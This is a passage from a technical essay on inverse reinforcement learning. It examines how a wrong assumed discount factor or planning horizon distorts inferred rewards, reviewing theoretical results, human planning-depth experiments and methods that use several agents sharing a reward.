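The two accounts fit the observed behavior equally well, but they give different predictions when both prizes are one step away. The analyst who attributes the agent's earlier choice to the wait will correctly predict that the agent now takes the prize that used to be farther away.

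### Why a small error carries no guarantee

In the two-prize example, a small mistake does little harm. Assuming 0.51 instead of 0.5 gives a far prize worth 2.92. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies when roughly correct assumptions, such as a roughly correct γ̂, ensure a roughly correct reward.

A model of behaviour can be treated as a function from rewards to policies. The agent's true function produces the data, but the analyst inverts a different one. The analyst's model counts as robust if every reward the analyst could infer has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter definition requires every such reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

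Some mistakes pass these tests. One common model is Boltzmann rationality, a close relative of soft-optimal choice in which the agent's probabilities depend on the value of acting perfectly from the next step on. An analyst who assumes it will still recover the right optimal policies from any agent that tries every action and takes the best ones most often, however strange its pattern of errors. A wrong temperature passes even the stricter test, because it only rescales the reward. (This requires the analyst to leave the unit of reward free, unlike in the two-prize example, where the near prize is fixed at 1.)

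A wrong discount factor fails both tests. Skalse and Abate prove this for every environment in which the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next, and for any pair of models whose predictions shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. The two-prize agent shows why the condition about most frequent actions does not help. It usually takes the near prize, but with a discount factor of 0.95 the far prize would be the best choice, with a discounted value of 2.44 compared with 0.95 for the near one.

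The proof depends on the free function Φ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with three states. The agent can go from s₀ straight to s₂, or make a detour through s₁. If we start with any reward function, add γ₁x to the reward for stepping into s₁, and subtract x from the reward for the step out of it, the two changes cancel for an agent with discount factor γ₁. For an agent with discount factor γ₂, they change the value of the detour by (γ₁ − γ₂)x. If γ₁ is 0.95 and γ₂ is 0.94, setting x to 1,000 changes that value by 10. Since x has no upper limit, the change can be made as large as we like, however close the two discount factors are, as long as they differ.

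In the earlier paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that if the two discount factors were close, the inferred reward would rank policies in a similar order. The later paper tests this with a distance between reward functions called STARC. To compute it, one removes from each reward function everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescales what remains to length 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Any reward that ranks some policies above others is 0.5 away from a reward that ranks them all equally. Up to constant factors, the distance also measures the most that one could lose by choosing policies with the wrong reward.

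Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor γ̂ differs at all from the agent's true discount factor γ, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward. They call rewards at this distance nearly orthogonal, which is slightly too strong because orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart by their formula, but 0.5 is still a very large error.

The distance depends on the discount factor used to rank the policies, and the theorem holds for any choice of it. The two-prize example has only one decision, so the true and inferred rewards produce either the same ranking or opposite rankings. At a discount factor of 0.95, the rankings are opposite and the distance is 1. At 0.5, they are the same, because someone that impatient should take the near prize whether the far one is worth 3 or 0.78. The error therefore does no harm to a system that plans with the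 agent's own impatience in the same environment, but it would harm one that tried to correct for that impatience.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. Few analysts would take seriously the reward in the detour example, which gives a bonus of 950 followed by a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards might exclude all such pairs, but then the analyst must be sure that the true reward is still allowed.

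Their 2022 paper gives an example of a restriction that helps. If only one transition can have a reward, they say, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true when outcomes are certain, but it can fail when they are not. If a quick route reaches the only prize half the time and a slow route always reaches it, a patient agent would take the slow route and an impatient one the quick route. The restriction does not apply when there are two prizes at different distances.

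Another response is to plan with the average of a bounded set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. This avoids an arbitrary choice of Φ, but they assume the discount factor behind the demonstrations is known. If the assumed value is wrong, every reward in the set contains the term (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)], and so does the average.

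### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also begin with a negative result. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's action probabilities match the person's and grows as the two differ more.

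Their negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. The person differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the dataset. In one example, the person greatly overvalues actions in a tiny interval around the one the analyst observed, but only if the reward parameter θ is close to 0. The analyst sees that action and infers that θ is close to 1.

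Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice. A wrong horizon looks very different, because short-sightedness pushes choices towards early rewards throughout the task, regardless of which actions the analyst recorded.

Their positive result needs two conditions. First, exactly one θ must fit the data best. Second, the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, for both the person and the model. This is called strong log-concavity. Under these conditions,

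expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The bound on the squared error in θ is linear in the divergence, so to make the bound on the error itself ten times smaller, the analyst must make the divergence a hundred times smaller.

For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

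where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. A small error in γ̂ therefore means a small divergence, except that the limit becomes very loose as either discount factor approaches 1.

Whether a wrong horizon meets the two conditions depends on the reward model and on the kind of limit. If rewards are unrestricted, the first condition fails, because shaping always leaves many rewards that fit equally well. Hong and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside because they regard it as separate from the question of a wrong human model, which largely explains why their conclusion differs from that of Skalse and Abate. The theorem about arbitrarily close discount factors depends on a free Φ. When only one reward fits, the analyst has no free Φ, and the remaining error shrinks as γ̂ approaches γ.

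Both conditions hold in the two-prize example, because there is only one unknown number and the agent decides only once, which gives the log-probabilities the required shape as long as the far prize's worth lies in a limited range. Yet the guarantee is useless for an error as large as using 0.95 in place of 0.5. If the analyst knows that the far prize is worth between 0 and 3, c is about 0.0066 and the divergence is about 4.1, so the bound allows an error of up to 35, while the actual error is 2.2. c is small because an impatient agent's choices barely depend on the worth of a distant prize, and it shrinks with every step of delay.

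The second condition can fail when the agent has more decisions to make after the first. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which violates log-concavity. This can happen because the value of a move includes the value of the best later option, and which option is best can change with θ. An agent that cares only about its immediate reward doesn't have this problem, provided the reward is linear in θ.

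Ada's depth limit violates both conditions. Her choice does not depend on the far prize, so her log-probabilities do not change with θ, and every value of θ fits them equally well. No positive c exists, so the theorem gives no bound.

Hong and colleagues also tested short-sightedness in simulation, on three grids much like the two-prize example. An agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose value the analyst had to infer, and 30 per cent of the time it moved in a direction it had not chosen. The agents had lower discount factors than the analyst assumed. The error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally and without jumps. This is good evidence that moderate short-sightedness need not be catastrophic when the analyst has only one number to infer. Their experiment with human data, from ten people landing a simulated spacecraft,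 concerned a different mistake, the players' tendency not to allow properly for gravity.

Skalse and Abate object that distance between parameters is a poor measure of harm. The two-prize table supports this objection. At γ̂ = 0.85 the analyst infers that the far prize is worth 1.03, and at γ̂ = 0.87 that it is worth 0.97. These estimates are 0.06 apart but rank the prizes in opposite orders. The estimate of 1.03 is nearly 2 below the truth but still ranks the prizes correctly.

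### An experiment with the assumed horizon

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) varied the assumed horizon and measured how well a robot then performed. The robot infers a person's reward only from the state in which she, Alice, has left a room. If a fragile vase is still unbroken after she has been walking around the room, she probably cares about it. The method assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps, considers the paths that could have led to the present state, and looks for the reward that makes this state most likely. The robot then follows a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the instructions it was given.

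To test the effect of a wrong T, the researchers varied the value that the method assumed and kept the number of steps the robot acted for fixed. They also had the method treat every starting state as equally likely, because when the method was given Alice's actual starting state, a wrong T often made it incompatible with her end state.

Assuming too short a horizon did more harm than assuming one that was too long. If the method assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, almost any goal could explain them, so it learns little about her reward. The robot then does roughly what it would have done with its instructions alone, and may walk straight through a vase that nobody told it to avoid.

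When the assumed horizon was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but did worse at learning what Alice wanted done. A vase still intact after 100 steps is even better evidence that she was careful than one intact after ten. In one environment, she had picked two apples and put them in a basket. This suggests that she wants apples if she had only a few steps, but that she hardly cares if she had 100, since she could have picked many more. In another environment, a toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice had used one battery and the train was running. If she had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until step 98 to put the battery in, and almost no reward would explain that delay.

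As in the bias formula, overestimating the horizon in the apple experiment makes a goal look less valuable. But "horizon" had a different meaning in this experiment. T was both the number of steps Alice had been acting and the number over which she planned, with no discounting. Lowering it made her more short-sighted and also removed most of the evidence about her, and Shah and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the lost evidence. In ordinary IRL, changing γ̂ doesn't change the length of the behaviour record. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that underestimating someone's foresight is generally worse than overestimating it. Testing that would require keeping the number of steps Alice acts fixed and varying only how far ahead the method assumes she looks.

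## When differences in planning look like differences in preference

An agent's behaviour has at least two causes, its reward and its planning horizon, and the analyst observes neither. The two may be unrelated. For example, how much a person likes sweet food doesn't indicate how many moves ahead they look at chess. But once the analyst has seen a choice, beliefs about the two become linked, because evidence for one explanation of the choice weakens the case for the other.

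The near prize (worth 1, one step away) and the far prize (four steps away) from the earlier calculation show how strong the link can be. Suppose the analyst thinks the far prize is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0.78 to the agent, and that γ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.95. After the agent takes the near prize once, the probability that the far prize is worth 3 falls from 50 to 32 per cent. If the analyst then learns that γ is 0.95, that probability falls to 0.3 per cent, because a patient agent who valued the far prize at 3 would almost never have passed it up. If the analyst learns instead that γ is 0.5, the probability rises to 48 per cent, because an impatient agent's choice barely depends on a distant prize.

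For a single agent, the planning horizon is an unobserved second cause of behaviour. Confounding in the strict sense also requires a common cause. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much of the difference in behaviour between students and retired people comes from taste. Age may have changed both what people like and how far ahead they plan. If both are true, taste and horizon vary together across the sample, and an analyst who ignores the horizon will attribute its effect on behaviour to taste. Age is the confounder here, and the horizon is the path through which it confounds. Measuring the horizon and comparing people who have the same one would block that path.

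If an experimenter randomly assigns some people to work under time pressure, any systematic difference in choices must be due to the pressure. But the experimenter still cannot tell whether the pressure changed what people wanted or how far ahead they planned.

### Two agents with the same taste

The impatient agent from the earlier calculation (γ = 0.5) values the far prize at 3. Suppose a patient agent (γ = 0.95) has the same tastes and the same temperature. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.95 for both infers the correct value for the patient agent, but infers a value of only 0.78 for the impatient one. The analyst therefore reports that the patient agent likes the far prize almost four times as much as the impatient one does, when they like it equally.

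Choosing a different value for both agents does not help.

| γ̂ assumed for both | Inferred worth to the agent with γ = 0.5 | Inferred worth to the agent with γ = 0.95 | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 31.90 | 28.90 |
| 0.7 | 1.61 | 9.14 | 7.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 3.00 | 2.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 2.59 | 1.88 |

If an agent's choices reveal a gap of g between the Q-values of the near and far prizes, the inferred worth of the far prize is (γ̂ − g)/γ̂⁴. The two agents' gaps differ by about 1.81, so their inferred worths differ by about 1.81/γ̂⁴, which is at least 1.81 for any discount factor up to 1. Collecting more choices only makes the analyst more confident in this difference, even though the agents value the far prize equally.

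An unobserved difference in planning horizon can also hide a real difference in preference. An agent with γ = 0.95 who values the far prize at only 0.78 takes the near one 78 per cent of the time, as does the impatient agent who values the far prize at 3. An analyst who assumes that both agents have the same discount factor will infer that they value the far prize equally.

### Does foresight really vary?

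This matters mainly because people differ in how far ahead they plan. The best evidence for these differences comes from games and puzzles, where the experimenter knows what the players are trying to achieve.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four by nine squares. They fitted each player's moves with a model that scores positions by counting useful patterns, such as three in a row with a free square, and searches ahead from the most promising moves. Planning depth in this model is the length of the best line of play it finds. Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played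 at least 100 games, it rose by about a hundredth of a move per game. Players in the laboratory also moved faster in later sessions, so they were not looking further ahead simply by taking longer.

In this model too, a player who learns to value a useful pattern more highly may look like one who has started to search further. Van Opheusden and colleagues could tell the two apart for the patterns in their model, but they acknowledge that players might use other patterns. They are also cautious about the absolute depths. In the best fits, players search four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report, and a different stopping rule for the search gives lower figures. The increase in depth with practice appeared under a range of stopping rules, so it is better supported than any particular depth.

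The players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of these points to overlooking fewer patterns on the board and only 36 to deeper planning. An analyst who compared experts with novices and adjusted only for depth would still miss much of what separates them.

People can also stop planning ahead when they reach a particular kind of event, however many moves away it is. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers use two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, in sequences of two to eight moves. Each move won or lost points. The largest win was always 140, but the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70 depending on the group. In the 140-loss group, an equally good route always avoided the large loss, so volunteers lost no points if they stopped considering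 a route as soon as such a loss appeared. In the other two groups, people lost points by doing this but did it anyway. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of breaking off the search was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

This behaviour could also come from a preference, a strong dislike of losses. Consider a route that loses 100 and then wins 140. Someone whose search stops at the loss values the route at −100. Someone who looks all the way to the end, but weighs the loss as if it were 240, values it at −240 + 140, which is also −100. The two explanations predict different choices on other routes. If the loss comes on the last move, stopping there overlooks nothing, but a person who hates losses will still avoid it. Huys and colleagues fitted models with either explanation and with both. People weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but the models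 accounted for the choices only when they included the broken-off search. Adding loss aversion to their best model did not improve it enough to justify the extra parameters.

An analyst applying standard IRL to the same choices would have had to attribute all of the avoidance to preference. The error would also have affected comparisons between groups, since volunteers with more symptoms of low mood stopped searching more often after large losses. A study of how mood affects the fear of losing could easily mistake this difference in planning for a difference in preference.

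The same person may also plan further ahead in one task than in another. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), participants traced a path on their phones to collect every gem in a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some grids could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. Eluchans and colleagues analysed data from 65 people who had tried at least 80 of the 90 grids. For each grid, they compared how many gems people collected before first turning back with simulations of eight planners, which differed only in how many gems ahead they looked. In each of the eight groups of grids, the planner that most often fitted best was the one that looked only as far ahead as it needed to solve the problem.

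A planner that adjusted its depth to each grid also fitted better than any planner with a fixed depth. But when Eluchans and colleagues added random moves to the planners, the adaptive one fitted no better than one that always looked eight gems ahead. It is also unclear how people could know the required depth before solving the problem. They may judge it from the look of the grid, or search a little way and go further only if that fails. If depth does follow the task, an analyst who compares one person's choices in an easy setting and a hard one cannot assume that the person planned equally far ahead in both.

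Evidence from brain damage is more limited. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) used the four-in-a-row game to test ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that earlier work had linked to planning. These patients planned less deeply than eight patients with damage elsewhere (one-sided p = 0.013), but the difference from 30 healthy people was not significant (one-sided p = 0.073). They also overlooked patterns on the board more than either comparison group did, and this effect was much clearer.

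Holton and colleagues mention that the patients may have planned less deeply because they discounted the future steeply, as some studies have found after such damage. The lower depth would then result from impatience, which could not be ruled out with a model that estimates only depth. When 69 people completed a simpler task with two choices in a row, the researchers found no sign of forward planning in any group, including healthy people. They connect this with the participants' age, since earlier studies had found less planning of this kind in older people. However, the task also gives people little reason to plan, because simpler strategies earn almost as much.

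There is strong evidence that planning depth changes with practice, and fairly good evidence that it changes with the task. Short time limits also reduce it. But all of these experiments measure moves in a game that lasts minutes, so they don't show that people differ as much in how they plan a career or a course of treatment.

### Wanting one thing and choosing another

Evans and colleagues were among the first to account for this problem in a method for inferring preferences. They describe someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette, so the person's choices are a poor guide to what they value. Their method infers the reward, the strength of discounting, the noise and the agent's beliefs together, starting from a prior over each.

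In their example, an agent goes to a doughnut shop in two episodes and to a vegetarian café in a third, taking a long route to the café. An analyst who allows only for random error concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts and went to the café by mistake. An analyst who also considers hyperbolic discounting can explain the long route as an attempt to avoid temptation, and infers a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

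Evans and colleagues gave 50 people the same three episodes, and 54 per cent said that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is not clearly a majority. But if people had simply taken the most frequent choice to be the favourite, nearly all would have said doughnuts.

In this method, the inferred taste and the inferred discounting depend closely on each other. If the café is worth little to the agent, no amount of discounting explains why it set out for the café. An agent that valued the café highly would have walked past the doughnuts unless it also discounted strongly. The episodes fit best when a higher value for the café is paired with stronger discounting, so a prior on one largely determines the estimate of the other.

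Steinhardt and Evans used a similar comparison to show how badly the standard assumption can fail over time. In their simulation, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 whenever she does it, and waiting carries a very small penalty, so a rational agent would start on the first day or never. After six days of delay, an analyst who assumes that she plans well, apart from random noise, is almost certain that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does finish, the analyst attributes the whole sequence to noise and is again about as uncertain about her preferences as on the first day. An analyst who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

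Steinhardt and Evans also point out that the available data often make long-term plans hard to see. Internet companies more often have short records of many people than long records of one person. In short records, two people at different stages of the same plan can seem to have different goals. Longer records also have gaps. A student's browsing history may show months of reading course notes, but not the exam or the job that the reading was for. The gap hides the reward that explains the reading from the analyst, much as a short planning horizon would hide it from the student.

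Knowing the agent's discount factor does not always solve the problem. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, a paper for the 2019 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, gives an example in which a model agent has a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, each with its own reward and discount factor. A doughnut is worth 1 to the fast system and −1 to the slow one, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1 respectively. The slow system makes the choice, but if it goes against the fast system, it incurs a penalty of ψ times whatever the fast system loses.

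If the snack is for now, the doughnut is worth −1 overall and the kale 1 − ψ, so the agent takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the snack will arrive t steps later, discounting changes the condition to

ψ ≤ 2(γ₂/γ₁)ᵗ

where γ₁ belongs to the fast system and γ₂ to the slow one. With the paper's values of γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and ψ = 5, the limit is 2 for a snack now, 3.3 for one a step away and 5.4 for one two steps away. The agent will therefore commit to kale two steps ahead but take the doughnut if it chooses any later.

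The experiment simulated 50 paths for such agents from each starting square on a grid with both snacks, and gave the IRL methods the true discount rates. Standard IRL still inferred that the agents liked doughnuts, because those that started next to the doughnut ate it. A helper relying on this result would offer a doughnut to someone whose slow system would rather have nothing. Methods that assumed the correct two-system model correctly inferred that only the fast system valued doughnuts. A method made the same mistake as standard IRL when it made the wrong assumption about whether the fast system anticipates the slow system's later decisions.

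These agents were simulated, so the experiment does not measure how many people are like them, but it does show that correcting the discount factor is not enough if the planner has the wrong form. In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) ran maximum-entropy IRL on simpler simulated agents and reports that each of three kinds of discounting changed the inferred reward considerably. The reward inferred from a mildly impatient agent still reproduced its behaviour well, however.

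### Other hidden causes

A short planning horizon can make good decisions look bad or make people with the same preferences seem to have different ones, but so can information that the decision-maker had and the analyst lacks. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, an analyst using standard IRL will conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

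Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing in this way. Their method fits one reward to all the recorded episodes, then holds it fixed and looks for the smallest adjustment to each episode that makes its actions look optimal. In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined a single turn, 1.1 when it determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined the two turns. In intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the adjustment was 13.7 when they hid everything except the time, and 5.6 when they used all the recorded measurements. Even with all the measurements, standard IRL matched only 63 per cent of the clinicians' actions, compared with 89 per cent after the adjustments.

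Benac and colleagues assume that clinicians act almost optimally on what they know, so their method attributes every remaining inconsistency to missing information. Yao and colleagues, whose example also comes from intensive care, attribute differences between physicians to different planning horizons. The records alone may fit either explanation. If two physicians have different horizons, they will sometimes treat the same recorded condition differently, and Benac and colleagues' method will adjust for this as if one of them had seen something unrecorded at the bedside. If all the physicians are equally short-sighted, their actions will be consistent and the method may find no missing information, because the shared reward can absorb the error.

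It would help to know which physician made each decision. A difference in planning horizon should appear across a physician's patients, whereas a fact missing from the records should usually affect the same patient's treatment regardless of who is deciding. This test is imperfect, since some physicians may be better than others at noticing things that nobody writes down.

Inattention is also a close rival explanation, as the overlooked patterns in the four-in-a-row studies suggest. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers who must reach a goal while avoiding cones and parked cars on a road with patches of ice. To test whether standard IRL could account for drivers with limited attention, the researchers let it add a bonus for driving over ice and adjust the discount rate. A driver who fails to notice the ice could then look like one who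 likes it, or one who cares little about what happens further along.

When other agents are involved, an agent's choices also depend on what it expects them to do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers language models' preferences from multi-round games, and notes that the value of an action can change with the assumptions about planning or the partner even when preferences stay the same. A language model that refuses to cooperate in the first round may give little weight to its partner's payoff, but it may also have failed to consider the later rounds or predicted that its partner would not cooperate either.

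An odd choice can have many explanations, so short-sightedness should not be the automatic one. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the café and doughnut routes without telling them what the agent knew, they favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation, and the researchers' model produced the same result. Temptation ranked lower because it explains these routes only if the values of the café and the doughnuts fall within a narrow range, while the other explanations require less specific conditions. People favoured temptation when they knew that the agent's beliefs were accurate and had seen it go to the café before.

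### Correcting a short horizon or respecting it

Suppose the analyst has ruled out these rival explanations and correctly inferred that an agent values the far prize at 3 and has γ = 0.5. A helper must still decide whether to plan with the agent's discount factor or a higher one. With the prizes at their original distances, planning with the agent's discount factor leads to the near prize, while planning with the higher one leads to the far prize.

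Even a helper that wants to leave people's impatience alone has to know their planning horizon, so that it can tell which part of their behaviour is impatience. If it mistakes impatience for a lack of interest, it brings the wrong prize even when both prizes are one step away.

The strongest reason to correct a short horizon is that the person would want it corrected, as the smoker who wishes to quit presumably would. The volunteers who stopped thinking at large losses were paid for points and gave up some of that money, so pointing out the win behind the loss would also have served their own aim. A helper should still allow for the extra weight they gave to losses, which may be a genuine preference.

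People who plan only as far as a problem seems to require are harder to classify, because planning takes effort and they may be right to save it. That is a reason not to make them plan further themselves, but it doesn't count against having a machine do the extra planning and show them the result.

When a person has conflicting preferences, no amount of data on their choices can settle which side a helper should take. According to the two-system paper, an advantage of its model is that one can say clearly whether an intervention helps, but this depends on the assumption that the slow system's reward is the person's true reward. Someone who thinks a life run entirely by the slow system would be rather joyless could reject that assumption without disputing any of the observed behaviour. Models of hyperbolic discounting raise a similar question about whether to count the person's preferences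 when they make a plan or when they later abandon it.

People sometimes state their own planning horizon. Yao and colleagues mention health apps in which users choose between short-term goals (less than a year), long-term goals (one to two years) and maintenance goals (more than two years). If a user asked for help over the next six months and the app planned for the next decade, it would override a fairly explicit request. The request could itself be short-sighted, though, if the user never looked at what a longer plan would involve.

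## Comparing agents who share a reward

Differences in planning horizon mislead an analyst who ignores them, but they can also help narrow down the reward. If several agents share a reward function and differ only in how far ahead they plan, that function has to explain all of their choices. Far fewer reward functions can do that than can explain one agent's choices.

The impatient and patient agents from the two-prize example (γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95), who both value the far prize at 3, show how much this comparison can achieve. Suppose the analyst knows that they share a reward, but knows only that each discount factor lies between 0 and 1. The impatient agent's gap of 0.3125 in favour of the near prize makes the far prize worth (γ̂ − 0.3125)/γ̂⁴, which is never more than 3.46. The patient agent's gap of 1.49 in favour of the far prize makes it worth (γ̂ + 1.49)/γ̂⁴, which is never less than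 2.49. The first gap alone would allow the far prize to have a negative value, and the second alone would allow a value of 1,000. Combining them limits its value to between 2.49 and 3.46, so the analyst can be sure that both agents value the far prize itself more than the near prize, which is worth 1.

### When the discount factors are known

With choices in many states, two agents can reveal much more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that if the analyst knows both discount factors, two soft-optimal agents can determine the whole reward function up to a constant. For each agent i, the reward satisfies

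r(s,a) = λ log πᵢ(a|s) + Vᵢ(s) − γᵢE[Vᵢ(s′)]

One agent leaves V free, but with two agents in the same environment the analyst can subtract one equation from the other, and the shared reward drops out:

λ log π₁(a|s) − λ log π₂(a|s) = x(s) − E[y(s′)]

Here x stands for V₂ − V₁ and y for γ₂V₂ − γ₁V₁. The analyst observes everything on the left. Comparing two actions in the same state removes x(s) and shows how much the expected value of y differs between them. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied states, these comparisons determine y up to a constant, and x follows. The known discount factors then give

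V₁ = (y − γ₂x)/(γ₂ − γ₁)

and V₁ gives the reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently varied" into a condition that an analyst can check. Let T_a be the J × J matrix of transition probabilities under action a, where J is the number of states. Stacking the differences T_1 − T_a for every other action a gives a single matrix, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when that matrix has rank J − 1. This means that for any assignment of values to states, unless all the values are equal, the choice of action changes the expected value of the next state in at least one state. Rolland and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of 100 squares with noisy moves, where they recovered the reward from two experts who differed only in their discount factor.

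The rank condition does not involve the discount factors, so in theory any two different values will do. But the analyst estimates the policies from data, and the formula for V₁ divides any error by γ₂ − γ₁. Discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95 multiply the error by 20, whereas 0.5 and 0.95 only about double it. Cao and colleagues make the general point that the equations must not be too sensitive to such errors.

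The condition fails whenever part of the state changes regardless of what the agents do, as the weather or the stock market does for most agents. Comparing actions that have no effect on tomorrow's weather can't show how much the agents value the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward then can't be identified from any number of experts.

However, an analyst does not always need the full reward. Skalse and Abate proved that one agent's choices generally do not show how it would act with a different discount factor. Rolland and colleagues show that the choices of two agents with known discount factors are often enough to predict how an agent with any third discount factor would behave in the same environment. Their result requires that some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after any other action leads to the same place. Moves on a grid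 meet this condition except at the edges, and the prediction still worked on a grid. A helper that is meant to plan more patiently than either of the two people it has watched needs this kind of prediction.

### Why a third agent helps

Yao and colleagues object that analysts rarely know the discount factors. In the algebra above, the analyst gets x and y from the data alone and uses the discount factors only in the last step. Any two different values γ̂₁ and γ̂₂ therefore produce a V̂₁, and hence a reward that fits both agents perfectly.

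Two agents do not even reveal which of them is more patient. If the analyst exchanges their discount factors, the reward

λ log π₁(a|s) + λ log π₂(a|s) − r(s,a)

reproduces both policies. The true reward appears in it with a minus sign.

A third agent provides a check, because the analyst can calculate V̂₁ by comparing the first agent with either the second or the third, and the two answers must agree up to a constant. The table counts equations and unknowns for an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, ignoring the constant in the reward.

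| Agents | Independent numbers in their choices | Unknown rewards | Unknown discount factors | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 39 | 1 | 10 too few |
| 2 | 39 | 39 | 2 | 2 too few |
| 3 | 48 | 39 | 3 | 6 to spare |

The first agent supplies three free choice probabilities in each of ten states. Each later agent adds only nine independent numbers, but also only one unknown. It adds nine because it shares the reward and can differ from the first agent only through y, which has ten values defined up to a constant. In general, with J states, three agents give J − 4 more equations than unknowns.

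Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, but in this case a short calculation does. In terms of the true values, the comparison with the second agent gives

V̂₁ = [(γ₂ − γ̂₂)V₂ + (γ̂₂ − γ₁)V₁]/(γ̂₂ − γ̂₁)

and the comparison with the third gives the same expression with 3 in place of 2. Suppose the rank condition holds and none of the three value functions is a weighted sum of the other two and a constant. One expression contains V₂ and the other V₃, so they can agree only if both terms vanish, which requires γ̂₂ = γ₂ and γ̂₃ = γ₃. The V₁ terms then agree only if γ̂₁ = γ₁.

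Two agents are enough if the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. Under the rank condition, each agent's choices then determine both V and r + γV up to a constant. Subtracting one agent's r + γV from the other's leaves γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂. Since V₁ and V₂ are already determined up to a constant, this difference generally determines both discount factors.

All of this depends on the agents choosing in many different states. In the two-prize example, each new agent adds one equation and one unknown discount factor, so there is always one equation too few. More agents could narrow the range of possible values for the far prize, but the equations alone would not determine its value.

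### Fitting one reward and several discount factors

Yao and colleagues developed two methods for this problem. Both assume that the experts share a reward that depends only on the state reached, and that each expert has a different, unknown discount factor.

Their first method extends Ng and Russell's linear program. The obvious extension adds up, over all the experts, the margins by which the observed actions beat the next best, and chooses the discount factors along with the reward. Yao and colleagues show how it fails in a toy domain with one real decision:

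- the first action leads straight to a final state worth 10, and succeeds 95 per cent of the time;
- the second leads to a stop worth 6, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time;
- the third leads to a stop worth 7, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

The agent reaches the final state one step after either stop. If a move fails, the agent stays where it is and tries again. The first action is best for discount factors below about 0.43, the second for those between 0.43 and 0.88, and the third for those above 0.88. The three experts always take different actions from one another.

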